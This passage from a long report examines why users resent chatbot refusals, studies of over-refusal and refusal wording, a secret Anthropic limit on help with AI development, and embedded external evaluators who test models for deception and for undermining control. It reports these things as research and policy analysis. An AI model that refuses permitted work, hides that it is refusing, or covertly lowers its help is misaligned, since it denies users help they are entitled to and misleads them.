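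If technical refusals show how much people mind not getting help, the lack of help explains 21 of the 37 points. Everything else, including tone, disagreement with the rule and suspicion of the company, would have to account for the other 16. This subtraction is rough because people ask for different things in the two cases. A rival chatbot that gives today's gold price may have made it up, but one that writes the rude joke has given the user exactly what they wanted. The missing help therefore probably matters more in ethical refusals, which leaves less than 16 points for the other reasons.

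Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, so distrust of a particular company can hardly explain the result, unless voters recognised a model by its style. They could have distrusted AI companies in general, but Pasch points out that votes don't show why people preferred one response.

Votes and ratings are also only indirect evidence of behaviour. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether people kept talking to a chatbot after it refused them. Language models write with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. He compared these cases, which comes close to an experiment because chance decides much of who gets the refusal.

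Kireyev applied the method to logs from 15 older models and had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of people who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for OpenAI's original GPT-4 from March 2023, while the effect was close to zero for OpenAI's later GPT-4.1-mini. If people left because they distrusted OpenAI, refusals by both models should have made people leave. However, the two models also had different users and the data came from different years.

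Staying in the conversation doesn't mean accepting the refusal. Someone who angrily rewords the same request counts as staying, and Kireyev thinks such persistent users explain the one set of conversations in which refusals seemed to increase further use. The measure also counts people as leaving if they agree that the chatbot was right and close the window.

None of these measures captures legitimacy. Low satisfaction doesn't establish that users think AI companies have no right to refuse, since people can accept a refusal without liking it.

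### The wording and the sense of being accused

How a chatbot declines seems to matter more than why the user asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot. Participants were asked to imagine having a particular reason for each request, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting to use the same jokes against a group of people. The chatbot either answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested something related, or gave general information without usable details.

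The type of response made a large difference to the ratings, while the imagined reason for asking made almost none. Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. General information without usable details drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. The type of response also influenced what participants considered ethically appropriate, which is closer to a judgement of legitimacy than satisfaction is.

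Participants playing malicious users reacted worse to refusals than those playing innocent ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that people resent refusals mainly because they feel falsely accused, since innocent users should then have minded more. But the participants were playing roles, and a real nurse whom a chatbot treats as a possible poisoner has more at stake than someone pretending to be a nurse.

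Real refusals often give people reason to feel accused. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could do, and 23 percent gave no reason. Only 6 percent referred to a policy or the model's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4 percent or less. Around 40 percent of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, even though clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

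Zappavigna's (2025) study of the language of refusals, *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, likewise found that refusals tend to raise the stakes of a conversation even when they open with an apology. Neither she nor Li and colleagues tested how users react, but the wording of a refusal could affect which complaint people make. "That would be wrong" directs attention to the user's conduct, whereas "my developer doesn't allow that" reminds the user that a company made the rule. Since so few refusals mention a policy, most give users little reason to think about the company's motives when they are annoyed.

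Better explanations seem to help, within limits. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals won noticeably more votes. Nahar and colleagues found that giving a reason made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were few, but not when there were many. If a company's chatbot refuses constantly, explanations probably won't prevent the annoyance.

In Zheng's experiment, the response that did best among the alternatives to a full answer looked cooperative but was deliberately vague, and it never said that it was refusing. Some participants may have minded it less because they didn't notice they had been turned down. That would improve satisfaction but hurt legitimacy, since people can't accept a rule they don't know about.

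### Perceived political slant

Americans see a political slant in chatbots. In a 2025 study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They showed the responses, without naming the models, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements about which way the responses leaned.

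Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models' responses to 18 of 30 questions as left-leaning. People found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's Gemini the most neutral. They perceived less slant when a model was instructed to be neutral, and this effect was especially strong among Republicans.

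The impression of a slant may have some basis. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested the models themselves and found that closed models scored as more culturally progressive than those whose weights anyone can download. But if people see a similar slant in products from eight companies with very different owners, effective altruism is an unlikely cause. Shared training text or similar training methods would explain it better.

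Participants in the slant study judged answers rather than refusals. A refusal can make a chatbot seem more biased, for instance when it praises one group but declines to praise another. This was one of the complaints behind Trump's order on "woke AI". The study didn't measure how often that happens or how much people mind. It also couldn't test whether the makers' perceived motives matter, because participants didn't know who had made the models. They might have seen more slant in the same answers if they had heard that activists ran the company.

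### Dangerous weapons and contested politics

Users object less to a refusal when the request is clearly harmful. Pasch ran the requests behind the ethical refusals through an automatic checker that flags dangerous or abusive content. Refusals of flagged requests won 11 percent of their contests, compared with 7 percent for the rest. Refusals of requests about illegal activity won 15 percent, while refusals of violent or sexual requests won only 5 percent, perhaps because much of that material was fiction.

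When someone asks for help with a serious crime, the rival model is more likely to refuse as well, which leaves the voter no better response to choose and may explain part of this difference. About half the contests over illegal activity ended in ties. The checker had not flagged 70 percent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were about things like crude jokes or cheating in video games. Much of the resentment in Pasch's data therefore concerns requests that few safety researchers would want a model to refuse.

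The votes also come from people who wanted an answer. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to make nerve gas, and for dangerous requests like that, the approval of the people asking matters less than whether the rest of the public thinks the refusal is right. Polling on which requests people want chatbots to refuse would help, but most surveys cover only safety rules in general.

Political requests differ from violent ones because reasonable people make them and disagree about the answer. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, compared the two. Its *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026) shows that models largely refused to satirise or justify violence, whether or not the country concerned had restrictive speech laws. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked models for flyers and poems with political criticism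 and compared refusals across countries. The Board warned that products built on these models could spread restrictions that reflect some governments' efforts to silence critics.

Here the suspicion is that companies defer to governments, perhaps unintentionally, which is unrelated to fear of extinction. A user whose chatbot won't write a flyer against a ruling party might blame cowardice or commercial caution long before effective altruism. An ideological label for safety researchers would probably reinforce this complaint only if users already believed those researchers had written the rule.

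Most people probably accept a chatbot's refusal to help with a biological weapon without thinking about who wrote the rule. But a broad biology filter can also block questions about their own blood test results. That could change their reaction, because they would then have to trust the company's judgement about how many harmless requests to block in order to stop dangerous ones.

### A limit that protected the company too

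The clearest recent dispute about a developer's motives concerned help with building AI. In June 2026, programmers noticed a passage in the long document that Anthropic published with Fable 5. According to the passage, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" when people asked for help developing the most advanced language models, and would not tell users.

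Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's safety reason for the limit, which was that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. But the limit would also slow Anthropic's competitors. The facts fit a sympathetic reader's view that it was a sincere precaution, a hostile reader's view that it reflected the ideology of people who want AI to go slower, and a cynic's view that Anthropic was protecting its lead.

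Within days of fierce protest, Anthropic promised to make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize." Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

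Distrust of Anthropic's motives was part of this dispute, but people also objected to the secrecy and the loss of help. The critics were often people whose work the limit would damage, and most of them would presumably have objected to secret interference from any company. Anthropic's concession suggests that it considered secrecy the most serious problem. We can't tell from this episode whether people would have accepted the same rule from a charity with no competitors.

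### An experiment on the maker's motive

None of these studies varied the motive people attribute to the developer. Zheng and colleagues varied the user's motive, Nahar and colleagues varied how often the chatbot refused and whether it explained itself, and Westwood's team hid the makers' identities. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on scientists, in which an alleged conflict of interest made people doubt a claim. That result may not apply to refusals, because a refusal isn't a factual claim and people can often judge for themselves whether a request deserved an answer.

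A direct test would show everyone an identically worded refusal from an invented company's chatbot. One group would read that the company's founders wanted to prevent accidents with AI, a second that they belonged to a movement with strong beliefs about humanity's future, and a third that they wanted to protect their profits. Half of each group would see the chatbot refuse a dangerous request, such as one for help making a nerve agent, and the other half would see it refuse a contested one, such as one for a speech on immigration.

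The contested request should be randomized between a speech for more immigration and a speech against it. Otherwise, participants might seem to dislike the company when they are annoyed that it refused to help their own side. Participants should say whether the chatbot was right to decline, separately from whether they liked the response. They should also say why they think the company made the rule, since a description that nobody noticed or believed can't have any effect.

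The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 55 percent of people accept the refusal from the safety-minded company and 50 percent accept it from the ideological one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers need about this many people in each group:

7.85 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, the terms in brackets measure how much individual answers vary, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Six groups would require about 9,400 people in total. Nahar's experiment had 599, and a study of that size could easily miss an effect that would matter to a company with millions of users.

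Testing whether motive matters more for contested requests than for dangerous ones takes even more people, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. If the label's effect is five points larger for contested requests, researchers need roughly 3,100 people per group, or nearly 19,000 in total. If it is two and a half points larger, they need four times as many.

The main possible results would point to different explanations:

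| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The ideological company gets less acceptance for both requests | Suspicion of ideology weakens refusals in general |
| It gets less acceptance only for the contested request | Motive matters when people can't see a good reason for the refusal |
| The ideological and profit-seeking companies lose equally | People dislike any ulterior motive, and ideology is nothing special |
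| Acceptance falls mainly when the chatbot refuses a participant's own side | Perceived slant or disagreement with the rule matters more than the company's reputation |
| All three companies get nearly the same acceptance, and participants believed the descriptions | Lost help, wording or the rule itself explains most of the resentment |

The design needs another group that learns nothing about the company. Without it, a difference in responses to the safety-minded and ideological companies could mean either that praise helped the first or that the label hurt the second. To also test the effect of feeling accused, researchers could give half the participants a refusal that criticises the request and half a neutral one, which would double the number of groups.

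People may also care more about a chatbot they use every day than about one they encounter in a survey. A company could follow up by varying the explanation it gives for real refusals, naming its safety team in some and its legal obligations in others, provided both were true. It could then compare how often users ask for a review, reword the request or cancel their subscription. Only the company could run that test, and it would have a commercial interest in the result.

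## What can safety researchers do about suspicion of their motives?

Letting outsiders check their work is the response with the most evidence behind it. Next, in descending order of evidence, researchers can make testable claims, justify each safeguard by the harm it prevents, find unexpected allies, make sacrifices, disclose their funding and drop the name "effective altruism". Nobody seems to have tested any of these responses on an AI safeguard, so the ranking relies on history, polls and experiments about medicine and the climate. Some critics also think the suspicion is partly deserved, and that researchers should change how they work rather than how they present themselves.

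### Letting outsiders check

Outside review lets people accept a finding without trusting whoever raised the alarm, as seems to have happened with the 1963 pesticide report. It ranks first because its evidence includes historical cases in which the safeguard went ahead, whereas most experiments measure only what people say they believe. It doesn't always work, as the inquiries into the stolen climate emails showed.

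In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

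That power mattered in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

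Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. A company could worry about this because it fears an AI race or because it has trade secrets to protect. METR could describe what it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its account of the rest.

Critics distrust METR for two different reasons. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it is far too close to Anthropic. Foundation for Freedom Online, in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), instead portrays METR as part of "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and objects that its chief executive has advocated open borders. Ideological labels can therefore be applied to outside checkers as well.

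METR's published findings fit neither suspicion very well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about models automating research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

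A loyal friend of Anthropic would be reluctant to criticise its evidence, as a zealot would be to call the risk low. Findings that go against a speaker's supposed bias deserve the most weight, by the reasoning in the earlier probability example. But a tactful friend might also criticise the method while accepting the conclusion. METR will face a harder test if it ever thinks Anthropic should not release a model.

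OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, although Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

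Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce acknowledges that it does not have employee-like access.

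Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot can read the company's internal messages, and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

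The most serious objection is that evaluators share funders and friends with the companies they check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits this is impossible to prove.

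An evaluator without ties to the AI safety community may have other problems. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a large consulting firm without such ties, but it pays Accenture for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

### Claims that other people can test

A researcher can also reduce the need for trust by publishing evidence that a sceptic can check. In the best experiment on this, which comes from medicine, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American physicians summaries of trials of invented drugs, and varied both the quality of the trial and who had paid for it (*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*). The odds that physicians would prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry rather than the National Institutes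 of Health had funded the trial, but about three times as high when the trial was very rigorous rather than of medium quality.

If the two effects simply combine, physicians would rate a rigorous trial with a suspect funder above a mediocre trial with a respected one. But rigor didn't remove their suspicion, since they marked down even industry's best trials. Physicians are also trained to judge trials, whereas most voters have no training in judging tests of AI models. Rigorous evidence should therefore work best on regulators' technical advisers and other scientists.

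METR's assessment of Anthropic is a fair example of a testable claim. Its main estimate was that scores on an index of AI ability were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reported that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptic who thinks METR exaggerates can start from the lower figures, but the redactions prevent outsiders from repeating the whole analysis.

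Researchers can also argue from past incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. People can check and accept that argument even if they have never worried about extinction.

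Incidents have limits as evidence, though. The break-in is a good reason to give evaluators access before a model is finished, but it is weak evidence about whether a much more capable AI would try to take over. Researchers limited to citing past incidents could say nothing about the dangers they fear most. They can instead commit to a threshold in advance, as Anthropic did with its early-warning threshold. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about that threshold was about evidence, not about anyone's beliefs about the far future. However, researchers who make precise predictions risk being publicly wrong.

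### The harm each safeguard prevents

The September Quinnipiac poll suggested that many Americans who want safety standards worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting on its own. An advocate who defends the standards only as protection from rogue superintelligence ignores the reason these people already have for supporting them.

When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were narrowly aimed at stopping the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A user could understand that purpose without knowing anything about effective altruism. Critics could also use it to judge later safeguards. A biologist whose questions Fable 5's filter blocked a year later could point out that the questions had nothing to do with weapons.

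The evidence that giving practical reasons for safeguards reduces suspicion is mostly indirect. Polls show that people support safeguards for practical reasons, but they don't show that stating those reasons wins over anyone who was suspicious. In large experiments on climate messages, even the successful messages moved attitudes by only a few percentage points. A good reason can also fail completely, as it did when Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

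A researcher who fears extinction but publicly discusses only fraud risks being dishonest. They do have a hidden motive, and a critic who finds their old blog posts will say so. The researcher could avoid this by admitting the larger fear and then explaining why the rule would be worth having even if that fear is mistaken. This works for most tests and audits, but not for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which is hard to justify without the larger fear.

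### Unexpected allies

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Another signatory was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and critics who call AI safety a substitute religion would have difficulty applying that label to him.

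Some religious conservatives have made the case for AI safeguards in their own terms. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump supporting AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Their readers would probably trust them more than a safety researcher from Berkeley.

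Experiments give some support to this approach. In the river pollution experiment described earlier, the lawyer was more persuasive when his background gave him a reason to say the opposite. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) found that corrections of false climate claims were most persuasive when they came from Republicans. But both experiments measured opinions about a problem, and support for a law is harder to win.

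Broad alliances have considerable drawbacks. Signatories as different as Bannon and Rice can agree on a few lines of text but may not agree on who should enforce a ban or how. Many safety researchers don't want a ban at all, and some work at companies trying to build what the statement would prohibit. Allies can also come under suspicion, as the group behind Bannon's 2026 letter to Trump did. An organiser who hides effective altruists' involvement risks losing allies when they discover it.

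### Sacrifices

A sacrifice can signal that a warning is sincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

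The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Its forecasters belong to the AI safety community and might have preferred to report a larger benefit, which makes the small figure more believable.

This estimate doesn't settle whether Amodei means what he says, because a sacrifice can reveal sincerity without accomplishing much. How much Anthropic gave up is better evidence. Six weeks could be expensive while competitors are still training, but Anthropic kept its smaller experiments going. It also has commercial reasons to improve its security and may gain from looking responsible. Jacob Coxon's resignation was a clearer sign of sincerity, because he lost shares and had no product to sell.

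The best evidence that sacrifice helps comes from climate research. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, asked Americans to judge fictional experts who advocated cutting emissions. Participants found experts with large home carbon footprints much less credible and were less supportive of the policies those experts recommended. Experts who said they had since reduced their footprint regained much of their lost credibility.

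These experiments are unusual because they measured support for policies, the last step of the chain. They also suggest why people are so reluctant to believe Anthropic, which warns about advanced AI while building it, much like a climate scientist with a private jet. But people can easily understand a household's carbon footprint, whereas few could say whether six weeks is a long time in AI development. A small sacrifice by a very rich company might also look like a stunt. For these reasons, sacrifice ranks lower than the experiments alone would justify.

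### Disclosing money and ties

Disclosure lets listeners decide for themselves how much to discount what someone says. The evidence that it also raises trust, as it is meant to, is poor. The physicians in Kesselheim's study trusted a trial less when they learned that industry had paid for it. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019) found that reviewers at a medical journal rated papers about the same whether or not they saw the authors' disclosures.

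Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice by about another $4, perhaps because they felt their clients had been warned. The clients discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guessed less accurately than clients who didn't know about the conflict.

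Unlike the advisers in the laboratory, an AI evaluator has a reputation to protect, so the harm may be smaller. Researchers also have good reason to disclose ties early. In the experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden, the Trump supporters who hadn't expected the endorsement lost the most trust. A safety researcher whose funding is revealed in a hostile newspaper article will probably lose more trust than one who listed it years before.

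Current disclosures leave a lot out. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has a standard for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they used to or are about to. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years.

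During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate but didn't reveal those talks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered OpenAI among other companies, and Bak-Coleman notes that its checklist didn't mention that one contributor had recently worked at OpenAI. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding, but a reader who discovered these facts elsewhere might reasonably wonder what else was missing.

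### Distance from effective altruism

The easiest response is to drop the label, but there is no good evidence that this works. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Critics within the movement objected that this played down a close connection. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had run the movement's largest funder and now works at Anthropic.

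That funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it changed its name because it planned to work with more donors, which may well be true. But the new name did little to protect it from criticism. Ten months later Gyges traced its money to METR under both names and compared the route to "a shell game", and the White House memo attacked effective altruism by name.

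A researcher who has never been an effective altruist should say so. One who has been can explain which of the movement's ideas they still accept. This takes longer but leaves critics nothing to uncover. Denying a real connection is riskier because it gives critics new evidence of bad faith.

### Suspicion that calls for reform

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the structure of the field, not anyone's character. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies and a charity funded by oil money had the same relationship with the groups that monitored pollution. METR's own policy sets a similar test of whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after reading all the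 details.

If that criticism is right, better messages would be a mistake even if they worked, because they would persuade people to trust a check that doesn't deserve it. Critics have suggested or implied several changes to the arrangements themselves:

- Evaluators could disclose past employment and job offers, and step aside from assessing a company they hope to join.
- A common fund or a government could pay for evaluations, so that no company or allied donor supports its own checkers.
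- A contract could give evaluators rights that a company can't withdraw after a bad report. Gyges doubts METR's independence partly because Anthropic can simply ask it to leave.
- The standard could bar a company's competitors from controlling its evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's assessors, in 2025. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, only that the standard would not expressly forbid it.

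These reforms also have drawbacks. Few people know how to test the most advanced models. Gyges puts METR's entire staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Many qualified evaluators have worked at an AI company or taken money from a donor with a stake in one, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude some of the most competent, at least until universities and governments train others.

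As a cheaper first step, Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The accountants wouldn't need to understand AI or have a view on whether it is dangerous.
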